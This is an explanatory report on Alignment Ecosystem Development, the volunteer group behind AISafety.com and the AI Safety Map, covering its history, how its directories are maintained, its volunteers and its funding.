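# Alignment Ecosystem Development: the volunteer group behind AISafety.com and the AI Safety Map

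## What Alignment Ecosystem Development is and how it came to run AISafety.com

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) is a small nonprofit and volunteer community that builds and maintains online resources for people working on AI existential safety. Its founder goes by plex on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public discussion of AI risk. People mostly know AED for AISafety.com, which lists AI safety organizations, jobs, courses, events, communities, funders and volunteer projects, and for the AI Safety Map, an illustrated map of the organizations and projects in the field.

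AI existential safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing human extinction. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* defines it to cover only extinction-scale dangers from future systems that can outsmart humans, and only when an AI acts in ways its designers and users did not intend. The definition excludes harm done by someone using an obedient AI.

Field-building is work, other than research, that helps a field grow and function. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, a tag page that plex last edited in June 2022, defines it as "the effort to improve the alignment ecosystem", where alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The priorities it lists include telling new people why AI risk matters, pointing them to the key resources and ideas, teaching them the existing literature and how to produce their own research, supporting existing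 contributors, and maintaining and improving the funding systems. A university reading group or a grant fund would count as field-building, but AED has mostly stuck to work that a website or an online community can do.

### The people

The *About us* page in an undated preview copy of AISafety.com (a test version that developers put online before changing the real site) lists four people as the core team.

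Søren Elverlin is the project lead and writes the back-end code. He founded the group AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the AISafety.com domain the next year. He also runs a reading group that has met more than 300 times. Bryce Robertson is the project manager. He closed his video agency to work full time on AI safety after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He describes himself on his Effective Altruism Forum profile as leading AED as a whole. Melissa Samworth designs the site and builds its front end.

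The fourth is plex, whose title is "Founder, advisor". The preview copy has Latin filler text in place of plex's biography, and it is unclear from the title what plex founded. It was probably AED rather than AISafety.com, since Elverlin had owned the domain for years before AED's volunteers had anything to put on it. More than 30 volunteers work with these four, and they tend to join for one project at a time, usually in development, design or user research. Only two members of the team draw a salary, one of them part-time.

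### Separate lists, then one site

Elverlin bought the domain about five years before the first AED launch with a firm date. The site hosted at least one forerunner of the present map. *Map of the AI Safety Community*, an undated LessWrong post, showed the field as a land of cities and borders, with each city sized by how much it seemed to contribute to AI safety. The map was also posted on AISafety.com. One reader downvoted the post because LessWrong's guidelines discouraged discussion of the community itself.

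AED grew out of a different set of projects that plex was starting and described, in early, undated forum comments, as "currently self-funded". One was an index of internet domains that plex held to keep them from squatters and make them available to future AI risk projects. Another was a monthly call where anybody could spend about five minutes pitching a project that would benefit from a few hours of a developer's time each week. By the third call, volunteers could also work alongside plex in a corner of an online coworking space.

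The lists came next, each on its own site. In *aisafety.community*, on October 28, 2022, plex and a co-author announced a public database of local and online AI safety communities. AED's team had picked the project as an easy win because new groups were forming quickly and nobody had listed them all in one place. Volunteers maintained the database, though an early reader who tried to add a group found that the document would not save the change.

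AI Safety Support published *Announcing aisafety.training* on January 21, 2023. The organization, which offered free career coaching, had been keeping a list of training programs, conferences and other events for its coaching calls, and now made it public. Work on the list went on in AED's server on Discord, a chat platform. One commenter was already looking forward to a single website that would replace a whole set of AI safety bookmarks.

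LessWrong user Hamish Doodles made the map, which appeared at aisafety.world on April 6, 2023. The credits in Hamish Doodles's *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* (2023) show how loosely these projects were connected. plex got the map started, and Nonlinear, an outside organization, paid for it with a bounty. The post also recommends several sister sites that "have nothing to do with me": the training list, credited to plex working from AI Safety Support's database; a list of videos by Jakub Kraus; and the communities list, credited to AED's volunteers. When asked who would pay for the map in future, Hamish Doodles knew of no plans.

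AED also maintained a list of funders, the Future Funding List, and a database of volunteer projects. By the end of 2023 it had some outside money. Longterm Wiki's *1-year stipend to continue building and maintaining key digital infrastructure* records $99,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, that October.

Elverlin (2024) announced the rebuilt site on LessWrong on May 17, 2024, in *AISafety.com*, a post he wrote with plex, Robertson and Samworth. They had often heard that people could not find the right resources, although the resources existed. They responded with a "list-of-lists" that community members would maintain. It covered seven kinds of resource, which were courses, communities, projects, jobs, events and training programs, funders, and organizations. Five of the seven came from lists that AED already kept. The jobs came from the board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice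 nonprofit, and AISafety.info supplied a reading guide. Most of the content was therefore already public when the site opened. Elverlin and the volunteers put it at one address, gave it a single design and promised to maintain it.

The older sites gradually became part of AISafety.com. AED had built aisafety.events alongside aisafety.training. An undated post, *New weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training*, announced a combined page on AISafety.com and a single weekly email to replace the two sites' newsletters. The volunteer projects had been part of a larger database for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Robertson has confirmed that the AI safety part of the database is now on AISafety.com and that AED maintains it. To his knowledge, nobody maintains the rest.

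The map took longest to move to AISafety.com. In *Map of AI Safety v2*, Robertson (2025) announced a new version, hosted on the site, on April 15, 2025, two years after the first. User feedback had convinced the team that the original was useful enough, and flawed enough, to be worth redoing. Robertson thanked four people for their contributions, including plex.

Even with everything at one address, many regular users knew of only one or two of the site's ten resource pages when the team interviewed them for a later redesign, though they often found the others useful once somebody showed them. The team hoped to raise awareness of the pages by making them more obvious in the top navigation. *New homepage for AI safety resources* says that the old version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user" and that the redesign mainly aimed to make the site more accessible and less overwhelming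 for newcomers, so that more of them would take further steps into the field.

Even so, the team has added to the site's original seven kinds of resource a list of advisers who offer free calls, a list of newsletters, podcasts and other media, a guide for donors, and a toolkit for people founding an AI safety organization. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) announced the toolkit, the site's eleventh page, on April 19 in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*. The idea for the toolkit came from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training program, who kept sending the same links to would-be founders.

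### What became of the projects

Alignment Ecosystem Development now lists four key projects on its page at every.org, a donation platform: AISafety.com, AISafety.info, an online course called *Agent Foundations for Superintelligence-Robust Alignment*, and EA Domains, the descendant of plex's domain index. The list is short mostly because six projects that were once separate are now parts of AISafety.com: the lists of communities, training, events and funders, the volunteer projects, and the map.

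Other projects have dropped from view and may have stalled. AI Safety Careers was meant to be a career guidance site. On Manifund, a website where projects raise money, plex wrote in about 2024 that it mostly needed writing and editing, and that volunteers had made some progress but a full-time contractor would be much faster. Robertson also made a deck of Anki flashcards to give people an overview of the field. He said the people he told about it were not particularly excited, perhaps because they distrusted shared decks. Neither project is among the four key projects or the eleven resource pages, though that doesn't prove AED gave them up.

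Sources differ on whether the monthly call is still running. One preview copy of the AISafety.com page *Volunteer projects*, dated March 24, 2026, lists it as "Paused", while another copy with the same date doesn't list it. An apparent preview copy of AISafety.info still invites readers to join. Anyone hoping to pitch a project should probably check with Robertson first.

Robertson is also the contact for several ideas on that page that have yet to become projects. Four of them are looking for an owner:

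- a platform for debates between alignment researchers who disagree
- an international network of AI safety organizations
- help for people who want to move from building more capable AI to making it safe
- a shared group for each year's PhD applicants

A fifth, a service for transcribing researchers' conversations so that AI systems could train on them, is on pause.

Responsibility for the Alignment Research Dataset, a regularly updated collection of writing on alignment that the AISafety.info chatbot draws on, appears to have changed hands. In an undated comment, plex described it as a dataset "we maintain". By March 2026 the contact was Olivier Coutu, and *Volunteer projects* included an appeal for someone to take over the maintenance. The project's status was still "Active", so that label guarantees little.

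### What AED owns and what it supports

The volunteer page lists projects that want help, whether or not they belong to AED. Most entries list a contact outside AED, and some come from organizations with their own agendas, such as a campaign for a global moratorium on large AI training runs.

AED supports AI Safety Quest, one of the outside projects, but does not run it. The volunteer organization helps newcomers find their way around AI safety and recruits its own webmaster, social media manager and volunteer recruiter.

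AISafety.info is harder to place because AED counts it among its key projects, but it is a separate project with its own leadership and funding applications. It began with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and his volunteer team created it. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding application from before the relaunch of AISafety.com, lists Miles as in charge of quality control and Steven Kaas as in charge of the writing fellows. It also describes plex as "the glue holding the project together" for the previous two and a half years, which explains why plex has listed the site among the results of years of self-funded work. The two sites have similar names and share some material, but AISafety.info answers newcomers' questions about AI risk, while AISafety.com helps them find something to do about it.

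AED's tie to AISafety.com is much closer, although it started as a partnership. Elverlin owned the domain, led the rebuild and paid the costs, while AED brought the lists and many of the volunteers. Descriptions of the arrangement still vary. On an every.org fundraising page, AED tells donors about the need for a central hub and adds "So we built it", then credits volunteers and Elverlin's own money. The team behind AISafety.info describe AED as "supporting" AISafety.com, the same word they use for its tie to AI Safety Quest. On *About us*, the AISafety.com team call themselves a small nonprofit and the site a community project, and don't mention AED. But a preview copy of the site's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, lists AED's work as building and maintaining digital infrastructure "like this site".

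In practice, AED runs AISafety.com with Elverlin as project lead, though the formal relationship between the group and the site is less clear. Robertson leads AED and manages the site, plex founded AED and advises the site, and Elverlin's reading group organizes through AED's Discord server. A funder would want to ask who holds the domain and what would happen to it if Elverlin and AED parted ways.

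## How the map and the directories are built and kept current

Lists of courses, funders and local groups go out of date quickly. For a long time AED changed entries only when somebody noticed a problem, until Robertson published a schedule for reviewing each list in full. The map is the easiest list to follow over time, because AED has built it twice and copies of the second version exist from two dates in March 2026.

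### Deciding what belongs on the map

The map is supposed to show the "key organizations, programs, and projects" in AI safety. AED doesn't seem to have published a rule for what counts as key, and it uses the word broadly. Alongside research groups and funders, the map includes individual researchers, the prediction market Manifold, and a house in Blackpool with free rooms for people campaigning to pause AI development. The broad selection suits newcomers who don't yet know what they are looking for, but an organization missing from the map can't tell whether AED rejected it or never heard of it.

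A stricter rule would not fully solve this. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts organizations and their staff. It includes organizations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) or contribute significantly to it. One reader thought that dozens were missing, and the author had never come across the ones the reader named.

Another option is to collect more information about each organization. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes an attempt for MATS, over several weeks in spring 2026, to find every organization in the field and establish its headcount and annual spending. Those figures would be more useful to a funder than AED's one-sentence descriptions, but somebody would have to redo much of the work to keep them current.

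AED's most debatable choice is to include capabilities research, work that makes AI systems more powerful. Twelve listings have this category, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Someone who thinks these companies are creating the danger could object that being on the map makes them look good and sends newcomers their way. But some of them employ many safety researchers, and it would be hard to understand the field without knowing who builds the systems. Giving them a separate, labeled area seems a reasonable compromise. Meta's absence is harder to explain. It also trains large models, and safety work can't be a requirement, since xAI and DeepSeek are listed only under capabilities research.

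### Choosing the categories

The announcement of the 2023 map listed seven kinds of entry: research organizations, blogs and forums, podcasts, YouTube channels, training programs, career support and funders. In March 2024, *Interactive AI Governance Map* announced a separate map for governance, the work of shaping laws and policies on AI. Nonlinear again provided money for it. One reader thought the new map would soon need a section for grassroots advocacy groups such as PauseAI.

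Robertson's April 2025 version of the map has 16 categories, each with its own area. Governance and advocacy are two of them, and research now has three (conceptual, empirical and capabilities).

The copy dated March 25, 2026 has 312 listings, by a hand count. If each is counted only under its first category, training and education is the largest group with 40, followed by empirical research with 34, funding with 33 and governance with 31. Podcasts are the smallest group, with six. Many listings have two or more categories, so AED doesn't have to fit each organization into just one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, began as a technical research organization and is now listed under governance, advocacy and conceptual research. Some placements are still odd. Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for assessing the risks of AI models, is listed first under capabilities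 research.

The picture is crowded, with more than 300 listings. Twelve of them are for AED and the projects it runs or supports, including one for AISafety.com and five for individual pages of the site. Below the picture, the second map has a searchable list of cards with the same data. The list is probably the better tool for anyone who knows what they want. At launch, the team was also considering a button to reset the zoom and recenter the map.

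### Collecting the entries

The data for the 2023 map came from a public spreadsheet that anyone could comment on. *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* also invited suggestions through a form and a Discord channel. AED keeps the second map's data in Airtable, an online database. Visitors send suggestions through a feedback form or in the comments under announcements, and the team then makes the changes.

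An open spreadsheet lets outsiders see the data, spot mistakes and reuse it. A database that only the team edits is easier to keep consistent, and open editing had already caused problems on AED's early communities list. The second map launched without a public link to its data, but Robertson said the team was looking into adding one. He has also offered to share the map's code with anyone who wants to build a similar map for effective altruism.

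On April 19, 2025, four days after the launch, a reader commented on Robertson's announcement to ask whether AED had left the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism off the map on purpose. Robertson replied the same day that it hadn't. Tarbell was already in the funders directory, and he had now added it to the map. By March 2026 it was listed under both training and funding. The omission suggests that adding an organization to one list did not automatically add it to the others.

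Robertson also looks for entries himself. His comment history shows that he took missing events from someone else's summary and told people who had written other posts that he had added their group or fund. Before using project ideas from posts that were about two years old, he asked the people who wrote them what they would change. Asking is slower than copying an entry, but the person who wrote it is usually the most likely to know that it is out of date.

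### What the other directories contain

- **Funders.** Each listing in *Funding* gives the type of funder, whether it is accepting applications, and the deadline if there is one. Funders can add themselves. The same database supplies a newsletter, which *New AI safety funding newsletter* announced in January 2026 after people running projects complained about having to track application windows.
- **Courses.** The self-study page has curricula and reading lists for people at different levels.
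- **Events and training.** According to *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, the combined page was "basically a collection of Airtable embeds", or database tables displayed inside a web page. AED has since made separate pages for events and training, and added the entry bar, the cost or stipend, and a list of programs that recur.
- **Communities.** Listings in *In-person AI safety communities* give the platform, the level of activity, and whether AI safety is the group's main or partial focus. The focus label lets AED include general effective altruism groups without presenting them as AI safety groups. The page also has an interactive map of more than 100 in-person communities.
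- **Jobs.** AED borrows these from 80,000 Hours, whose job board it filters for AI safety. The page updates automatically, so it costs AED very little work, but AED also inherits 80,000 Hours' decisions about which jobs to include.
- **Media.** *Media channels* gives the name, description and type of each source. *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, which announced the page in March 2025, called these the team's "top recommended sources", so this list is more selective than the others. When a reader suggested additions, Robertson added some of them.
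- **Advisers.** After one comment on the announcement of this page, Robertson offered to arrange a listing by private message.

### Checking and correcting

Robertson described his schedule as a minimum, in addition to immediate corrections. The table below compares it with the update labels on the site's home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, in a copy from late March 2026.

| List | Planned checks | Last update shown |
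|---|---|---|
| Map | Links every month, full sweep every three months | Yesterday |
| Funders | Open or closed status every two weeks, full sweep every three months | 1 week ago |
| Events and training | New entries twice a week, dates and deadlines every two weeks | Yesterday |
| Communities | Full sweep every three months, perhaps a request to organizers every six | 2 days ago |
| Courses | Full sweep every three months | 2 weeks ago |
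| Advisers | Full sweep every three months | 1 week ago |
| Jobs | Automatic | Today |
| Media | None in the published schedule | 2 weeks ago |
| Donation guide | Links every three months, full review every six | 9 months ago |

Most of the labels fit the schedule, but the donation guide's doesn't. Either the team had missed a review, or it had reviewed the guide and changed nothing, and the label doesn't show which. Each label also gives one date for a whole page, so correcting a single listing can make the page look current even if nobody has checked the rest for months.

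The labels used to be hard to find. One reader was about to suggest adding them, then noticed one by accident and recommended moving them to the top of each page. Robertson put them under the page titles.

He has generally been responsive to complaints about design, though one fix can cause another problem. In the thread under Elverlin's 2024 launch post, a reader found the gray text hard to read and wanted the menu at the top of the home page. There was also a complaint about flashing images in the introductory video. The team later brightened the text and redesigned the navigation. Under the announcement of the second map, another reader said they hadn't realized at first that the donation guide contained a link. Robertson explained that brightening the surrounding text had made the links less obvious, and said the team would look for ways to make them stand out. The same reader thought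 the map looked "cool, at minimum", but wasn't sure it was useful.

### How much work the upkeep takes

AED hasn't published how many hours it spends on upkeep, but the two copies of the map allow a rough estimate of how often listings change. Between March 7 and March 25, 2026, AED made at least eight changes: it added one listing, removed one, and edited the name, description or category of six others. That is about three changes a week. At that rate, AED would make about 160 changes a year, or one for every two listings. However, eighteen days is a short sample, and the team may have been in the middle of a larger review of the listings.

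If each change takes 15 minutes, including finding out about it, the changes would take about 45 minutes a week. If checking a listing takes three minutes, a sweep of 312 listings every three months would take nearly 16 hours, or a little over an hour a week. With an hour a month for broken links, maintaining the map would take slightly more than two hours a week. If a proper check takes ten minutes instead of three, the total rises to about five hours.

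The time needed for the other directories is harder to estimate. Checking the status of 61 funders every two weeks, at two minutes each, takes an hour a week, and the quarterly sweep adds about 15 minutes. Two searches for new events and training programs might take 90 minutes each, and checking dates and deadlines might take another hour. If the remaining lists have 300 entries between them, checking them every three months adds a little over an hour a week.

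The total is between eight and nine hours a week, or 16 to 18 if every task takes twice as long. Searching for events and training takes nearly half of that time and is the least certain part of the estimate, which leaves out newsletters, programming, design and managing volunteers. Even without that work, keeping the lists current looks like a part-time job for one person. That is manageable for a team with two paid members but a lot to expect from a volunteer who might leave.

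### Retiring dead entries

AED gave projects that have ended a "graveyard" on the second map instead of deleting them, because the team saw value in keeping them viewable. Someone planning a new organization can find out that a similar one existed and perhaps ask its founders what went wrong.

It is difficult to trace a particular listing to the graveyard. The General Purpose AI Policy Lab, a French group, was on the map's searchable list on March 7, 2026 but was gone by March 25. AED may have moved it to the graveyard or removed it for another reason. Lightspeed Grants, which gave out $8 million in 2023 and has been inactive since, is a clearer example of a project that stopped. The funders directory still lists it, with a note that it is inactive, but the map's searchable list does not.

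AED treats dormant blogs differently from defunct funds. Paul Christiano's alignment blog keeps its ordinary listing, with a note that it is no longer active but has a good archive. This makes sense, since people can still read it.

On March 19, 2026, 35 of the 61 entries in the funders directory, *Funding*, were not accepting applications. Many of these funders were only between rounds. For example, an earlier copy of *Funding*, apparently from the beginning of the year, lists Tarbell's reporting grants as open until March 8, and by March 19 they were marked "No". Keeping such funders visible helps people plan for the next round, and visitors can filter them out. But GiveWiki, a charity evaluator that is no longer active, is also marked "No", and visitors have to read its description to learn that it won't reopen.

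AED's rule for removing funders is unclear too. Between the two copies, AED dropped six entries, including the Thiel Fellowship, a general program for young people who skip or leave college. It kept Emergent Ventures, which is about as broad, and the Nonlinear Network, whose last round was in 2024.

A funder's entry can be correctly marked as open even after one of its programs has closed. The directory had one entry for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, and marked it as open. According to a list of funders on Manifund, Coefficient Giving's program for career development and transition funding closed and moved to BlueDot Impact, a training organization, on September 4, 2026. Someone using the directory to find that program could go to the wrong organization.

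### Competing lists and the choice not to rank

AED set out to put scattered lists in one place, but other people keep making new ones. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from July 2026, gives each funder's background, reasoning and figures, and refers readers to AISafety.com as "another database". *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of organizations, researchers, projects and funds. Some overlap is useful because each list can include entries the others lack. But it also means several teams have to notice the same closure, and a funder has to correct its details in several places.

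The grantmaking.ai team plans to go further than AED by adding a "trust and signal layer" to help funders decide what deserves support. AED mostly describes organizations and leaves readers to judge them. This avoids disputes with groups whose cooperation it needs, and a small team could hardly assess 312 listings well. But a newcomer looking at 40 training and education listings gets little help telling good from weak.

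One reader proposed publishing the share of applications each funder had approved in the past year, so that people with financial responsibilities could judge their chances before leaving a job. Robertson put the idea in AED's feedback database but worried that low rates might discourage people. The reader answered that many people had been afraid to leave a job without some idea of their chances, and that none had seemed overconfident. The directory still had no approval rates in March 2026.

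AED's descriptions are also less neutral than they appear. On the map, AED credits Google DeepMind with "a strong safety team", while its description of OpenAI mentions that roughly half of the company's safety researchers left during 2024. The home page makes outright recommendations under *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, featuring BlueDot Impact as the standard introductory course and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as "Best for medium to large projects". SFF also provides most of AISafety.com's funding. The recommendation may well be sound, since SFF is one of the field's largest funders, but AED should disclose the connection beside it.

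## How volunteers and money are found and organized

AED depends on volunteers for much of its work. It finds them through its Discord server, a web page listing projects that need help and, at least in the past, its monthly calls.

### How a volunteer gets in

In *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs*, the team asked readers to send feedback through the Discord server. The AISafety.com reading group also uses the server to organize its fortnightly discussions of papers and essays. Newcomers can therefore spend time around the group before offering to help. *In-person AI safety communities* lists the server's activity level as "Active", compared with "Very active" for PauseAI.

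The calls suited people who wanted to help but didn't know with what, since they could hear several pitches on one call. plex also advertised an online conversation, *Introduction to AI alignment ecosystem*, about projects that people could join or found. The calls appear to be paused, and the closest substitute is individual advice. AISafety.info's *Volunteer* recommends booking video calls with both AI Safety Quest and 80,000 Hours. AI Safety Quest, which Alignment Ecosystem Development says it incubated, is probably easier to reach, because 80,000 Hours turns some applicants away.

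Anyone who has a project in mind can email its contact person. According to AISafety.info, almost any skill can be useful, including communications and general organizing. In March 2026, AISafety.com needed more specific help: user research and testing, promotion, search engine optimization, and programming other than CSS, the language that controls how a web page looks.

AISafety.info's recruiting page features Mateusz Bagiński, a volunteer who joined its team in September 2022 with some software engineering skills. Over the next year he put in several hours a week when he had time. Among other things, he optimized the site's chatbot and moved its whole database of articles into Google Docs. He may not be typical, since a recruiting page is likely to feature someone who stayed, and AED doesn't seem to have published how long its volunteers usually stay.

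Moving a database suits a volunteer because the job has an end. AISafety.com's volunteers also tend to take on one project at a time, and a finished design or set of user interviews is still useful after the person who did it has left. Checking 61 funders every two weeks is ongoing work, so it is harder to hand to someone who might be busy next month.

### The projects page

One copy of *Volunteer projects*, dated March 24, 2026, has 34 entries, of which 17 are active, 14 are seeking an owner and three are paused. Another copy with the same date has four more: the monthly call, a proposed travel fund for people in poorer countries, a proposed public ranking of memes about existential risk, and Third Opinion, a nonprofit that wants help with its social media.

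Of the active projects, only AISafety.com clearly belongs to Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED). AED counts three others as partners: AISafety.info, AI Safety Quest, and EA Gather, an online coworking space that needs volunteers to greet new arrivals. Most of the rest belong to outsiders. For example, Kabir Kumar's AI-Plans, which collects and scores plans for solving alignment, needs a designer and people to submit and criticize plans.

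Some of the active projects overlap. Matt Brooks's AI Safety Feed gathers posts and research from several sites and uses AI to summarize and rate them. John Beshir's Unified AI Safety Feed is meant to give each reader a personalized selection of much the same material. Another project, a directory of research teams, would partly overlap with AED's map. AED can introduce the volunteers to one another, but it has little power to make them combine their projects.

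The paused projects are AED's transcription service and two that belong to other people. Politicians on AI Safety tracks what political candidates think about AI policy, and needs web developers and researchers. TRecursive makes interactive, tree-shaped maps of AI safety research. Its founder, Myles Heller, no longer has enough time for it and wants someone else to continue the idea independently.

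GiveWiki's "Active" label is doubtful, like the Alignment Research Dataset's. *Volunteer projects* marks GiveWiki as active and asks for people to help it grow, but five days earlier AED's own funders directory had described it as no longer active. The Stampede chatbot framework is also marked "Active", but it needs a new developer to take over, and few could because it uses Elixir, a fairly uncommon programming language.

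### Ideas without an owner

Six of the 14 ideas that need an owner come from the Center for Existential Safety. Robertson is the contact for four of the other eight, and four other people are each the contact for one.

The projects vary widely in size. Agustín Covarrubias is the contact for a searchable list of quotes by notable people who support AI safety, which one person could probably start in a weekend. Leonard Bereska suggests translating key documents for readers in Germany, France, Japan and Korea, in a form people could share on WhatsApp. The Center for Existential Safety would like someone to set up several off-grid places to live and work around the world that could withstand global catastrophes. That would require land and a lot of money, and it is hard to see how an unpaid volunteer could begin.

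The list is probably long because people can think of a project in an hour but need months to run it. Robertson's four ideas fit this explanation, since each would need someone to keep running it after the launch, and volunteers who come for one project at a time are poorly suited to that.

But size can't be the whole explanation, since the list of quotes has no owner either. Several people who work in AI safety communications have suggested it, but PauseAI already has something similar, which may have put volunteers off. Volunteers may also think some of the ideas are bad. One proposal would score people by the hours they have spent reducing existential risk, as a rough measure of their foresight and altruism. Someone who spent years on a useless project would score higher than someone who solved an important problem quickly.

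The 14 unclaimed ideas could mean that the page doesn't work, or they could be what remains after volunteers have taken the best ones. AED could find out more by showing when each idea was posted and keeping a list of the ideas that found an owner.

### The paid core

AISafety.com relaunched in 2024 on a "shoestring budget", with Elverlin covering costs himself. In *AISafety.com Fundraiser*, Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) asked the public for money to pay a designer, a content maker and a developer. An undated copy shows $0 raised toward a first milestone of $100. AED's one-year stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund may have paid for some of the work.

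The site now runs on about $100,000 a year from SFF. According to *About us*, this pays for website hosting, similar costs, and 1.25 employees, presumably one full-time and one quarter-time. That leaves at most about $80,000 per full-time position, before any taxes or fees.

AED has about 50 paid hours a week, counting a full-time job as 40 hours. The higher estimate for upkeep in the previous section would use about a third of them. The rest has to cover design, programming, fundraising, newsletters and looking after more than 30 volunteers. If ten volunteers each gave three hours a week, they would add 30 hours, but paid staff would spend some of their own time explaining tasks and checking results.

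The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for AED's general support. The money goes to AED's fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for projects without their own charitable status. The fund had awarded $10,000 of the total before the round ended.

Twelve evaluators took part in the round. Each estimated how much good each applicant would do with additional money, and they adjusted their estimates during discussion. Tallinn set the weight given to each evaluator's judgment and could change the final amounts. The six evaluators in the main track recommended $86,000 of AED's grant, and the three in a track concerned with freedom recommended the other $5,000.

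SFF also simulated an extra evaluator by averaging everyone's estimates, and this one gave AED nothing. That may be because a few evaluators liked AED much more than the others did, or because the money they recommended already covered everything the average evaluator thought worth funding. The reason probably matters to AED, since SFF can change its evaluators between rounds.

AED's share of the round was about a quarter of one percent of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended. OAISIS, the organization behind Third Opinion, got $251,000. Through its projects page, AED therefore directs volunteers to at least one group with a much larger grant than AED's.

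The team describes its SFF money as annual, but the 2025 grant is the only one to AED on record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) doesn't list AED, though it includes $47,000 for AISafety.info, also through Ashgro. The list covers most, but not all, of that round's recommendations, so it doesn't quite rule out a grant to AED. If AED spent its Long-Term Future Fund stipend on schedule, the money ran out around October 2024, and AED may have had a funding gap before the SFF grant arrived.

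The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepted applications for its 2026 round until April 22 and expected to announce the main results in September. It is unclear whether AED applied or received funding.

### AI Safety Camp as a source of teams

A project that needs several people for a few months could also recruit them through AI Safety Camp (AISC), a part-time online program. For the camp that ran from January to April 2026, would-be leads submitted proposals by late September. The organizers guaranteed each lead at least one call and gave them three weeks to improve the proposal before judging it. They considered how the project would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might cause, and whether the lead was likely to finish it.

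The organizers then published the accepted projects and opened applications for team members. Leads reviewed the applications for their own projects and had until December 21 to choose a team. Leads had to commit at least ten hours a week. The call for leads set no minimum hours for team members, but teams met weekly and planned their own working hours. The organizers had no money for stipends when they announced the camp.

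This could suit AED projects with a clear end, such as building a new directory or interviewing users, but it would be less useful for upkeep, which is continuous. Leading a team would also be a serious commitment for AED, because ten hours is about all the paid time a quarter-time worker has in a week.

There is no documented case of AED recruiting a team through AI Safety Camp (AISC). No AED project appears among the 29 proposals in Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024* or in the camp's list for 2026, and the 2025 list doesn't seem to have one either. Whether AED has proposed anything for the 12th camp, in early 2027, is unknown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records show that it recommended $200,000 of Tallinn's money for AISC in the same 2025 round that funded AED. Ashgro is the fiscal sponsor for both AISC and AED.

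The camp has accepted field-building projects from other people. In *AISC 2024*, Linda Linsefors proposed training two people to run the next Virtual AI Safety Unconference, an online event that Linsefors had organized several times and no longer wanted to run. Linsefors warned applicants that past attempts at delegating had not gone very well and that important information often got lost.

However, more recruits may not be what AED needs most, because it has plenty of ideas and volunteers but few people who can take responsibility for a project over several years. AI Safety Camp's organizers described a similar problem in a funding appeal, writing that there are now many programs for newcomers and that the community's bottlenecks have moved to "salary funding and org management". They still argued that new talent would be needed, but their concession is notable because they were raising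 money to train newcomers.

### When people or money leave

Turnover is most damaging when only one person understands the code or has the contacts. Whoever takes over Stampede or the Alignment Research Dataset will have to learn how someone else's software works. AI Safety Careers lacked a writer rather than a programmer.

AED has responded partly by paying a full-time employee, so somebody is still there when a volunteer leaves. It has also moved its separate lists onto one site, which leaves fewer places to look after, and it advertises openly for new maintainers. But AED sometimes takes on other people's projects. For example, it reported that Julia Karbing had handed over management of an index of local groups for AI Safety Fundamentals, a set of introductory courses. This helps the field, but each project AED adopts gives its small staff more to maintain.

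A lot also depends on Robertson. He manages AISafety.com and is the contact for the paused call and for six of the 34 entries in *Volunteer projects*. AED doesn't seem to have published a plan in case he leaves. A shared email address and a second person who knows each project would be an easy start.

Depending on one funder is harder to fix. In *About us*, the team writes that the two paid members decide what to do based only on impact, and that this has been "totally aligned" with their funders' goals. This agreement helps AED while it lasts, but it means nobody knows how AED would cope with a serious disagreement with its funders.

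Tallinn's ability to give could also change for reasons unrelated to AED. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Tallinn and other major funders have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies could both shrink AED's grant and make it harder to replace. A commenter on Chen's questions thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less in such a world, but AED would still have salaries to pay.

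SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to help organizations find other donors. Tallinn promises this money on the condition that outsiders also give, and applicants who accepted the arrangement were evaluated more favorably. More than half of AISC's recommended grant was a matching pledge, but none of AED's was, so AED could receive its $91,000 without raising anything. That was probably sensible for a group whose public fundraiser had shown $0, but it also gave AED less reason to look for a second funder.

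## How the work is meant to reduce AI risk, and whether it does

AED doesn't seem to have published a full theory of change, meaning the chain of steps by which its activity is supposed to produce the result it wants. However, the team's announcements and profiles contain most of one. Robertson leads AED to make it more likely that "humanity's transition to a world with artificial superintelligence goes well", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The team's nearer aim, in *About us*, is to "multiply global AI safety efforts". The steps in between are roughly these:

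1. People want to help but can't find the courses, groups and funders that already exist.
2. AISafety.com shows them what is available.
3. They take a course, join a group, apply for money or start a project.
4. The field produces more safety work, or better work.
5. The risk from AI falls.

The team has stated the first three more or less directly, while the last two are inferences from its aims. Nobody at AED seems to have publicly explained how a visitor who takes a course ends up doing useful safety work, or which kinds of work would lower the risk. plex has written about the second question elsewhere, and is pessimistic about much of the field's current work.

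### Whether people lack information

Some outside evidence supports the complaint that led the team to build the site, that people couldn't find the right resources. A former member of AI Safety Support, commenting on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, recalled a survey in which a substantial fraction of applicants wanted help that already existed but didn't know about it. The commenter couldn't remember the figure but thought it was between 20% and 70%. That range is very wide, but even the low end would be one applicant in five, and these people had already found AI Safety Support.

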